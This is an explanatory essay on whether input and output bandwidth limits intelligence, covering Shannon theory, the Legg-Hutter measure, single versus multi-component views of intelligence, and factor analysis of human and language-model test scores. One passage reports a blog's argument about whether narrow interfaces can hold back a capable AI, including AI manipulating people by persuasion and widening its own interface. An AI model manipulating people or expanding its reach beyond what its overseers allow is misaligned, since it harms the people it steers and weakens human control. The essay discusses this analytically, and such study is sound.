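# One number or many components: how intelligence depends on input and output rates

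## The proposal that input and output rates limit intelligence

Any animal, person, robot or computer program that acts in the world takes in information and expresses information through its actions, both at a finite speed. A person can read only so many words a minute and type even fewer, and a robot has a limited number of cameras and motors. Some writers propose that these speeds limit how intelligent a system can be. On that view, past some point, a better brain or program makes no difference unless input and output also get faster.

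The proposal's meaning depends on what intelligence is. If one number can rank systems by intelligence without losing much that matters (the scalar view), then a given input and output rate might set a maximum for that number. Intelligence may instead be a profile of separately measurable components, such as perception, memory, planning and abstraction, with no uniquely correct way to combine them (the multi-component view). A slow channel could then severely limit one component without affecting another. The proposal is stated in terms from communication engineering, and much of the confusion around it comes from using those terms loosely.

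### Bits, rates and delays

Information is measured in bits. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the information in a message as the logarithm of the number of messages the sender could have chosen. With logarithms to base 2, the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. Ten two-position switches hold ten bits, and a decimal digit holds about 3.3. The measure excludes meaning, which Shannon called "irrelevant to the engineering problem", so a telegram announcing a birth may carry the same number of bits as one announcing a death. Predictable messages carry less information. E is more common than Q in English, so a reader can partly guess the next letter, and each letter carries less information on average than it would if all were equally likely.

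The input rate is the number of bits per second that a system receives through its sensors or as text. The output rate is the number it expresses through actions or text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, illustrates the output rate with typing, where it equals the characters typed per second multiplied by the average information per character. Only actions that change the text count, so pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing. An output rate is therefore defined relative to a task. Measured this way, people's output rate is around ten bits per second across a wide range of tasks.

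Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Shannon's simplest case is the teletype, a typewriter that works over a wire. It has 32 symbols, each worth five bits, so a machine that sends *n* symbols per second has a capacity of 5*n* bits per second. Throughput is the rate the system actually achieves, which may be far lower, as when the operator pauses or sends the same letter repeatedly.

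Real channels are noisy. For a channel with a limited range of frequencies, a limited average signal power and steady random noise, Shannon derived the result that engineers now call the Shannon-Hartley formula:

$$C = W \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *W* the width of the frequency range in hertz, *S* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. A telephone line with a frequency range 4,000 hertz wide and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 26,600 bits per second. Doubling the frequency range at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles the capacity. Doubling the capacity by strengthening the signal alone would require a signal about 10,000 times as strong as the noise. From here on, "bandwidth" means bits per second, as it usually does in writing on intelligence, though engineers often use it for *W*.

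Shannon proved that a suitable code can bring the transmission rate arbitrarily close to *C* with arbitrarily few errors, and that no code can exceed *C* without a definite frequency of errors. Approaching this limit adds delay, because the coding scheme groups the message into long blocks and the receiver has to wait for a whole block before decoding it.

Latency, the delay between an event and the system's response, differs from rate. A lorry carrying a thousand ten-terabyte hard drives on a ten-hour journey transfers over two trillion bits per second, but the ten-hour delay makes it useless for a conversation. A doorbell transmits only about one bit, but does so immediately. For machines that move, delay can matter more than rate. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes how a robot that processes a scene too late responds to an outdated state of its surroundings and begins to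 lose stable control.

The proposal needs one more piece of theory, the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the true state of something, *Y* a sensor reading of it, and *Z* whatever a system computes from the reading alone. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Later processing cannot add information about the source. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate can draw on what number plates generally look like, but if the blur has erased the difference between a 3 and an 8, no amount of computation on that photograph will bring it back.

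### A threshold from the narrower channel

*Interface bound agents #3*, a blog post by billjackson7, combines capacity and the data processing inequality in an argument about AI agents. A sensor delivers at most *C* bits per second about the world, so the agent's estimate of the world can contain no more than that, however good its reasoning. For example, sampling a sound *f* times a second preserves frequencies only up to *f*/2, and speech occupies roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. An agent could follow slow Morse code at one sample per second and fast Morse code at 100, and speech becomes intelligible at 8,000.

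The same argument applies to acting. In billjackson7's example, a robot has to arrange ten objects on an eight-by-eight grid. Each object needs two three-bit coordinates, so the arrangement takes 60 bits to specify (just under 59 if no two objects may share a square). A controller that sends one bit per second needs a minute to send them. If vibration shakes objects out of place within about ten seconds, the robot can never finish, whatever its intelligence. Without the vibration, it would finish slowly.

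The main question for billjackson7 is whether a narrow interface can hold back an otherwise very capable AI system. billjackson7 tentatively extends the argument to persuasion. An AI that steers people as if by hypnosis seems unlikely, because a conversation carries perhaps a few hundred bits per second each way and the listener's state of mind keeps changing over the hours or days that the plan needs. The post leaves open whether an AI could widen its own interface over time.

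Joshit Mohanty (2026), in *A vs. I in AI*, gives the idea a symbol and a formula. Mohanty presented the paper in January 2026 at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences. It proposes that embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world, faces a bandwidth-limited threshold of intelligence, $T_h$, which arises from

$$B = \min(C_{sens}, C_{act})$$

where $C_{sens}$ is the capacity of the sensing channel and $C_{act}$ that of the acting channel. The smaller capacity counts. Suppose a warehouse robot's cameras deliver ten million bits per second and its arm accepts commands worth 100 bits per second. Then *B* is 100, and a camera twice as good leaves it at 100.

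*B* is a number of bits per second and $T_h$ is a level of intelligence, so deriving $T_h$ from *B* requires a rule that relates bandwidth to intelligence and a scale for measuring intelligence. If intelligence is a single number, one rule is enough. But Mohanty takes intelligence to be multi-dimensional, with components that depend on bandwidth in different ways. Each component would then need its own rule, and the resulting thresholds would have to be combined into one, if a single threshold still makes sense.

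Mohanty makes another amendment, which goes back to Shannon's remark about meaning. Capacity is measured in bits, but in Mohanty's account intelligence operates on concepts. Mohanty therefore separates physical bandwidth, $B_{io}$, from representational capacity, $B_{rep}$, which is the range of distinctions and concepts that a system's internal descriptions can express. Two people who look at the same chessboard receive much the same bits, but only the one who knows what a fork is sees that a knight threatens two pieces at once. The two quantities may not share a unit, because physical bandwidth is an amount per second, whereas a range of concepts looks more like a stock.

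The paper names three ways to pass the threshold. New sensing methods could expand *B*, and better representational frameworks could make better use of the same bits. The third way is "reconceptualization within higher cardinality ontologies". An ontology here is the set of kinds of thing used in a description, and cardinality is the size of a set, so the phrase presumably means rethinking a problem using more basic categories. Under the formula, new sensors raise *B* only where sensing is the narrower channel, so they would not help the warehouse robot. And if better concepts can take a system past $T_h$ without changes to its sensors or motors, then $T_h$ cannot depend on physical bandwidth alone.

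Input and output rates can also matter without setting a threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, lists input and output speed among the advantages of digital systems over biological ones, and expects it to be a major advantage even under diminishing returns. On this account, each increase in speed helps less than the last, but no particular rate is a limit.

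### What taking the minimum assumes

The minimum in Mohanty's formula has a respectable ancestry. Peng, Genewein and colleagues (2018), in *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling*, model a robot as two channels in series. The state of the world produces a percept, and the percept alone produces the action. Write Ω for the world, *X* for the percept and *A* for the action. Applied in both directions along this chain, the data processing inequality gives

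$$I(\Omega;A) \le \min\{I(\Omega;X),\; I(X;A)\}$$

So the narrower of the robot's two channels limits how closely its actions can reflect the state of the world. Treating this as a limit on intelligence requires some assumptions.

One assumption of the minimum rule is that sensing and acting are links in a single chain, with fixed and separate capacities, so that output cannot improve input. In many systems, however, acting changes what the sensors receive next. A person who cannot make out an object picks it up and turns it over, and Peng and colleagues mention robots that push objects to tell them apart or handle them to judge their weight. *Empowerment* (2013) measures this effect as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later.

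Even in a simple chain, the minimum of the links' capacities is the most the chain can carry. *Coding Schemes for Line Networks*, a paper on relaying data through a chain of stations, points out that the chain reaches this limit only if the intermediate stations process what they receive. If they just pass it on, the end-to-end rate is generally lower. For example, a link that flips one bit in ten at random has a capacity of 0.53 bits per transmitted bit. If two such links are joined directly, they flip 18 bits in 100 and the capacity falls to 0.32. A station between them that corrects the first link's errors can bring it back up to 0.53. In a robot or an animal, the mind is the station between input and output, so the minimum rule assumes that the mind can use both channels fully.

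The proposal also assumes that no internal limit is tighter than the input and output rates. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) gives three separate constraints on any physical agent: finite memory, finite computing and a finite channel to its environment. If an agent's computing can handle fewer bits per second than either its sensors or its motors, the formula needs a third term for computing, and that term sets the limit. Computing and communication capacity can differ, and *Living Together* (2017) measures the difference by dividing a system's computing power by its communication bandwidth. It treats this ratio as a basic property of any intelligence.

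The last assumption is that stored knowledge cannot replace fresh input. In the model of Peng and colleagues, an agent that can process no information about its present situation acts on its prior, a fixed pattern of behaviour that can work well where the world rarely varies. *Empowerment* includes a version of its model in which the agent stores what its sensors registered and uses it in later decisions, so an action may depend on information that arrived years ago. For example, people can find the light switch at home in the dark. *From AGI to ASI* notes that digital systems can also pass their stored experience to one another and replay it, but cautions that watching someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make one's own.

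### Four quantities behind one word

Discussions of intelligence often use "bandwidth" interchangeably for the rate of information flow, the total information received, the delay, and the speed of internal computation. One of these can change without changing the others.

Total information is rate multiplied by time. A channel of one bit per second, open for a year, delivers about 31.5 million bits, or four megabytes, which is somewhat more than the plain text of *War and Peace*. A system with a slow channel and a good memory can therefore accumulate more information than one with a fast channel that opens only briefly. Storage also lets a slow receiver take in a fast message. billjackson7 repeats a wartime story, warning that it may be apocryphal, about German submarines that recorded their radio messages and sent them speeded up in a short burst. Allied operators, who took messages down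 by ear, could not understand the bursts until they recorded them and played them back slowly. This let the operators work at their usual rate, after a delay.

Computing speed is the easiest of the four to mistake for a rate of input or output, because quick thinkers tend to answer quickly in daily life. Chess shows the difference. If a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, a move carries at most about five bits, and a game of 40 moves carries at most 200 bits from each player. With one minute on each player's clock, the rate is around three bits per second. In a postal game at a move a day, the rate is more than fifty thousand times lower, yet the play is usually better because each move gets a day's thought. To find out what the rate itself contributes, an experiment would have to slow the exchange of moves while keeping the thinking time fixed.

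## The arguments over measuring intelligence by one number

Mohanty's threshold needs a scale, and the most ambitious candidate comes from the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys earlier definitions and condenses them into a single definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then turns that definition into a formula that gives any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, a single number.

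### The Legg-Hutter measure

In the formula's setting, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or test can take this form.

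The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments whose rules are computable and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long record of coin flips almost always has no description much shorter than itself.

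The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ weights each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit of program length, so success in an environment with a 10-bit program counts about a million times as much as success in one with a 30-bit program. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

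Some of the resulting rankings are intuitive. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have paid off after which observations would outrank Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter are less sure where people would rank. They allow that some learning algorithms might score higher than people, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

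No program can compute *K* for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score, and a practical test would have to sample environments. Legg and Hutter accept this because they set out to define intelligence and leave testing for later. A more awkward problem for the bandwidth proposal is that the formula counts turns and has no term for seconds. An agent that takes a year over each action gets the same score as one that takes a millisecond, if they choose the same actions. Legg and Hutter left out resource limits deliberately. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just for having a smaller brain. Because the formula ignores time, a limit in bits per second can't be translated directly into this measure. Someone would first have to add a clock to the environments, for example by making the coins land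 every two seconds whether or not the agent has guessed.

### Which machine measures the complexity

The length of the shortest program, *K*, depends on the language it is written in, or formally on a reference machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because a program written for one machine will run on another if it comes with a translator, which adds a fixed number of bits. In the Legg-Hutter measure, however, those bits are in an exponent. Suppose that one environment rewards an agent for going left and another for going right, and that their shortest programs are 10 and 13 bits long. Going left then counts eight times as much as going right. On a different machine the lengths could be 13 and 10, which would reverse the ranking of an agent that always goes left and one that always goes right.

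Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the machine is unrestricted, the effect can be as large as the scale allows.

Leike and Hutter's results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, it gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. To make it perform badly, Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever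 after the first deviation. Then they choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it gets almost all the weight. An AIXI built on that machine will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, because it expects almost no reward if it deviates. It never discovers its mistake, because an agent that never deviates can't distinguish this environment from an ordinary one.

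An AIXI with these fears can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine. On the rigged machine, the chosen policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if that policy is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter also give a simpler way to make an ordinary AIXI score badly. They put, say, 99% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and the best agent scores at least 0.99. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

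Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the rigged machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One suggestion is that a natural machine should need only short translators to and from some familiar machine. But a rigged machine can also meet this condition. In Leike and Hutter's construction, if the tiny reward is a thousandth, a ten-bit translator is enough in one direction. The length of the translator in the other direction depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the two machines' starting point and the policy, and a policy of doing nothing has a short description. The suggestion also leaves open which machine should count as familiar. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still uses the measure as a reference point but grants that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

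So the formula can define a single number for every agent, and the definition is precise once someone has chosen the machine. But the formula gives no reason to prefer one machine's number to another's.

Other critics object to the weights or to the breadth of the tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, call the Legg-Hutter definition infeasible because a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is a good objection to universal intelligence as an engineering goal but a weaker one to the measure, which can still rank systems that all score far below its maximum.

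Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is bad at chess by the standard of computers and seems good only because humans in general are bad at it. Similarly, they think human intelligence seems general because people can't perceive their own blind spots. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that under real limits on time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

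Both sides may be right about intelligence as they define it, but only a definition that limits time is useful for studying bandwidth. A slow channel can deliver as many bits as a fast one given unlimited time, so a limit on input or output rates can show up only when time is short.

### From many goals to no single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel start from nearly the same definition of intelligence as Legg and Hutter but reach the opposite conclusion. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They argue against what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings at least roughly in order along one line.

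One argument against measuring intelligence by a single number is that there are enormously many possible goals and environments, and success in one often comes without success in another. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and in interstellar space almost all their plans would fail at once. To turn these uneven abilities into one number, a tester has to divide the possible tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, measure the system on each, and choose a formula for combining the results, such as a plain average or one that heavily penalises a system for being hopeless at something important. There are several defensible ways to make each of these decisions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result. They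 conclude that any single scale is arbitrary.

This would matter less if a single underlying capacity drove performance on every task, as correlations between people's test scores might suggest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. Picking out objects in a cluttered room requires very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this ability and solving verbal puzzles belong to the same construct. But leaving vision out of intelligence would exclude a large part of what most people's minds do, and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

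The Legg-Hutter measure needs no division into types, because it includes every computable environment, and it derives the weights from program length. But Leike and Hutter's results show that someone must still decide the weights, by choosing the reference machine.

How much the conclusion rules out depends on what the scale is for. Governments publish a consumer price index although there is more than one sensible way to weight bread against rent, and the index is useful because its weights suit a stated purpose. An intelligence score could work the same way. A warehouse operator knows roughly how much grasping matters compared with conversation, and can weight a robot's scores accordingly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they treat general intelligence as always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Their argument counts against a scale meant to rank all systems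 for all purposes, which a universal threshold of intelligence would need.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject the claim that odd mistakes prove a program doesn't really understand what it classifies. Critics base this claim on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which can give absurd answers when researchers alter a photograph in ways that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of images that people can't see. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions, and nobody takes optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. The same caution applies to successes. A language model's high score on an IQ test shows that it can do IQ tests, but not that it has the broader abilities that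 may accompany a high score in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that the critics are assuming a linear model, but the critics' argument requires the stronger assumption that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system. A single scale alone doesn't make an odd failure decisive, because a system can have a high average and still fail badly at one task. In weightlifting, anyone who can lift 100 kilograms can also lift 50, but minds don't seem to work like that. A robot whose slow camera link keeps it from catching a ball might still be excellent at proving theorems.

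The philosopher Susan Schneider had earlier discussed AI systems with such uneven abilities in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). She calls them "savant systems" if they far exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others, and uses "strict AGI" for a system that matches the cognitive abilities of a normal human. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer "strange intelligence", partly because many autistic people find the idea of a savant objectionable.) Schneider's examples were the chatbots of the time, which could write a ten-page paper in seconds but invented facts and tended to agree with whatever the user believed. No developer would remove superhuman skills just to match the human profile, so Schneider expects that AI could become superintelligent without ever being strict AGI.

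Several of the superhuman skills on Schneider's list involve speed, such as writing a paper in seconds or finding ten quotations in milliseconds. Faster input and output wouldn't obviously fix the deficits, such as inventing facts. If that is right, higher input and output rates can make a system's profile of abilities more uneven as well as raise it.

### When the weights decide the ranking

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that a test has two components, perception and planning, with scores from 0 to 1. System A scores 0.9 on perception and 0.3 on planning, and system B scores 0.5 on perception and 0.6 on planning. If perception has weight *w* and planning has the remaining 1 − *w*, then A ranks above B only if

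$$0.9w + 0.3(1-w) > 0.5w + 0.6(1-w)$$

This simplifies to $w > 3/7$, or about 0.43. With equal weights, A wins by 0.60 to 0.55.

How a test is divided into components can change the result even when the components are weighted equally. Suppose the test's designer decides that planning a route and planning a budget are separate skills, and gives each of the three components a third of the weight. If each system scores the same on both kinds of planning as it did on planning in general, A's total falls to 0.50 and B's rises to 0.57, so B now wins although neither system has changed.

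System C, which scores 0.9 on perception and 0.7 on planning, dominates B because it is better at both. C therefore ranks above B under any choice of positive weights, and splitting planning in two doesn't change that. The weights still affect the size of C's lead, which is close to 0.4 if perception carries nearly all the weight and close to 0.1 if planning does.

Faster input could plausibly produce dominance, because a system that can ignore the extra bits it doesn't need should do at least as well on every component as it did without them. Real systems may be less able to ignore unneeded bits.

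Dominance also requires a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that over all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. Suppose someone claims that agent C dominates agent B. If the two ever behave differently, they do so after some particular sequence of events. One can construct an environment that produces exactly that sequence, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as B did and none to one that acts as C did. B does better in that environment, so C doesn't dominate it. Such environments are contrived, and most people would leave them off the list, but someone then has to decide which tasks belong on it.

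### Superintelligence without a single scale

Two groups who take superintelligence seriously have explained why they don't think forecasts of it depend on a single scale of intelligence. Such forecasts often sound as though they do, with machines approaching the human level on that scale and then passing it.

One reply is in *From AGI to ASI*, which treats machine intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the top. The paper says that it doesn't use the Legg-Hutter score literally. It suggests that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest, though a strict restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. It also predicts that actual systems will have jagged abilities, some above the human level and others below it.

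The definitions in *From AGI to ASI* make this combination coherent. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly as good as the median human at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, has to be superhuman at virtually all tasks of human interest. For a single problem, the paper compares ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on it for ten years with the technology of 2010.

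That definition of ASI comes close to dominance, so it hardly depends on weights. The word "virtually" allows some exceptions, but they would have to carry a lot of weight to change the ranking. If an AI beat the experts by 0.1 on 99 tasks out of 100 and lost by 0.5 on the remaining one, the experts would rank first only if that task carried more than a sixth of the total weight. The reply therefore works for systems that are far ahead on almost everything, but it doesn't settle how to rank systems between AGI and ASI. Two such systems may each be better at something, in which case their order depends on the weights, as it did with A and B. A bandwidth threshold would be hardest to locate in that range, because a slow channel could hold back some abilities while others continued to improve.

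The other reply comes from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that warns against building superintelligent AI. They answer no to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* and accept that AI may run into bottlenecks and plateaus, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they argue that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

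The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a large and important gap can exist even without a single scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees are better climbers, but no reasonable weighting of abilities would put them ahead of humans in science or engineering. The comparison doesn't show whether AI will open such a gap, how wide it would be, or which bottlenecks matter. For example, an AI with a limited output rate might be far better than people at mathematics but worse at cooking.

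Yudkowsky and Soares also defend the idea of general intelligence, though they admit they can't define it formally. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* they describe generality as a matter of degree that depends on how much a system can learn. Deep Blue could play only chess, while the algorithms behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could also learn to play excellent chess and Atari video games. It is easy to accept that the newer algorithms were more general because they could do what Deep Blue did and more.

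In their other example, Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Beth is better at finding her way to new places and could help to design the streets of another town, but Alice may be faster on the routes she knows. Beth is the more general learner, but she doesn't dominate Alice. Someone who only drives to work and the shops might reasonably prefer Alice's method.

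*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a third page of the supplement, divides the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards an outcome. It describes something closer to a natural scale, but only for prediction, because everyone's forecasts can be checked against the same reality. Steering has no neutral standard of success, since two equally skilled generals may want opposite things.

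The standard is a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose that a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of a blue sky. If the score were simply the probability itself, reporting 80% would score 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and claiming certainty would score 0.80, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. With the logarithm, the forecaster does best on average by reporting 80%, and a forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong loses infinitely many points. Logarithmic scores also add up across questions, so the total is the same whether the forecaster is asked about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other.

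With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, the same unit as the information a channel carries, so a tester can calculate exactly how much an input improves it. If rain and sunshine are equally likely, the best forecast scores −1. A perfectly reliable one-bit message about tomorrow's weather raises the score to 0, and no one-bit message can improve the expected score by more than one bit. The total still depends on which questions the tester asks. A forecaster who is good at weather but bad at share prices will rank higher when more of the questions are about weather.

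## What test scores show in people and in language models

The choice of questions would matter much less if forecasters who were good at predicting the weather were usually good at predicting share prices too. People's mental abilities do tend to go together in this way. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in several subjects with how well they could tell musical pitches apart, and every pair of measures correlated positively. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.) Classics and French correlated at 0.83. The weakest correlation, surprisingly, was between pitch discrimination and music, at 0.40. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in almost every set of mental tests they have given people.

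Spearman proposed that a general ability, *g*, contributes to performance on all the tests. Statistically, *g* is a general factor, a variable that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across many tests. It typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people's scores. Language models' scores often show an even larger general factor. These results don't show that intelligence is close to one quantity, which a narrow channel would limit as a whole. The reason lies in how researchers derive a factor from a table of scores.

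### How factor analysis works

The table has one row for each test-taker and one column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to the same average and spread, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. With a single factor, the model of a score is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of test-taker *i* on test *j*, and $g_i$ is the test-taker's position on the factor. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test is linked to the factor, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck. If these specific parts are uncorrelated across tests, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The analyst therefore looks for the loadings whose products best match the observed correlations.

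For Spearman's data, the loadings are 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French and 0.65 for music. From these, the model predicts a correlation of 0.84 between classics and French (Spearman observed 0.83) and 0.62 between classics and music (he observed 0.63). Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (how widely its scores spread) that the factor accounts for. This share averages 63% across Spearman's six measures.

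If one factor leaves sizeable correlations unexplained, the analyst adds another, and has to decide when to stop. One method is parallel analysis, in which the analyst generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors that account for more variance than their counterparts in the random data. Henry Kaiser's looser rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than a single test does. Many studies of AI use principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that summarises all the variance in the table, including what is peculiar to each test.

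### Why people's abilities correlate

One factor could not fully explain human test scores, because similar tests correlate more strongly than their loadings on *g* predict. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 sets of test results and arranged abilities in three layers. General ability is at the top. Below it are about eight broad abilities, including reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, memory, visual perception and speed. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling, are at the bottom. Carroll's hierarchy can describe a person with both a single general score and a profile of separate abilities, since two people with the same general score can differ widely in visual perception.

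The hierarchy describes the correlations but doesn't explain them. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, showed that positive correlations could arise with no general ability at all. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, people vary in each, and a test score is the sum of the processes the test draws on. One test draws on 60 of them at random and another on 40. On average the two tests share 24 processes, so their scores correlate at about $24/\sqrt{60 \times 40}$, or 0.49. Tests that draw on fractions *p* and *q* of the processes correlate at about $\sqrt{p} \times \sqrt{q}$. This is a product of one number for each test, as in Spearman's model, so a factor analysis would produce a general factor.

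Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, review the objections to Thomson's account. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although a narrow test ought to draw on few processes. They also noted that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how solid this evidence is, and they think some overlap between tests is inevitable because nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one thing.

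Their own explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. The mathematics comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j \neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

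Here $x_i$ is the level of ability *i*, $a_i$ its growth rate, and $K_i$ the level it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. $M_{ij}$ is the amount of help that ability *i* gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help from the others. Take two abilities that help each other with a strength of 0.2. The first one ends up at

$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + 0.2K_2}{0.96}$$

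and the second at the mirror image of this. Even if the limits $K_1$ and $K_2$ are unrelated across people and vary equally, the finished abilities correlate at 0.38. Nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence.

Van der Maas and colleagues show that when all the interactions are equally strong, the mutualism model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Scores from one occasion therefore couldn't distinguish the two, but data on growth might. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and people who started out better at the puzzles improved more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, whereas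 the theory of a single underlying ability doesn't. This is only moderate evidence for mutualism, because two abilities over a year and a half are a small part of mental development. It also doesn't exclude a contribution from Thomson's overlaps or from some general cause.

A general factor may or may not be a cause. Van der Maas and colleagues compare temperature with an economic index. The readings from a set of poor thermometers are correlated because the temperature causes them all. An economic index also summarises figures that move together, but it doesn't make any company succeed. After a century of research, researchers haven't agreed on whether *g* is more like the temperature or the index, or on what it would be in the brain if it were a cause.

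### Language models have a dominant factor too

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The results form the same kind of table, with models in place of people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

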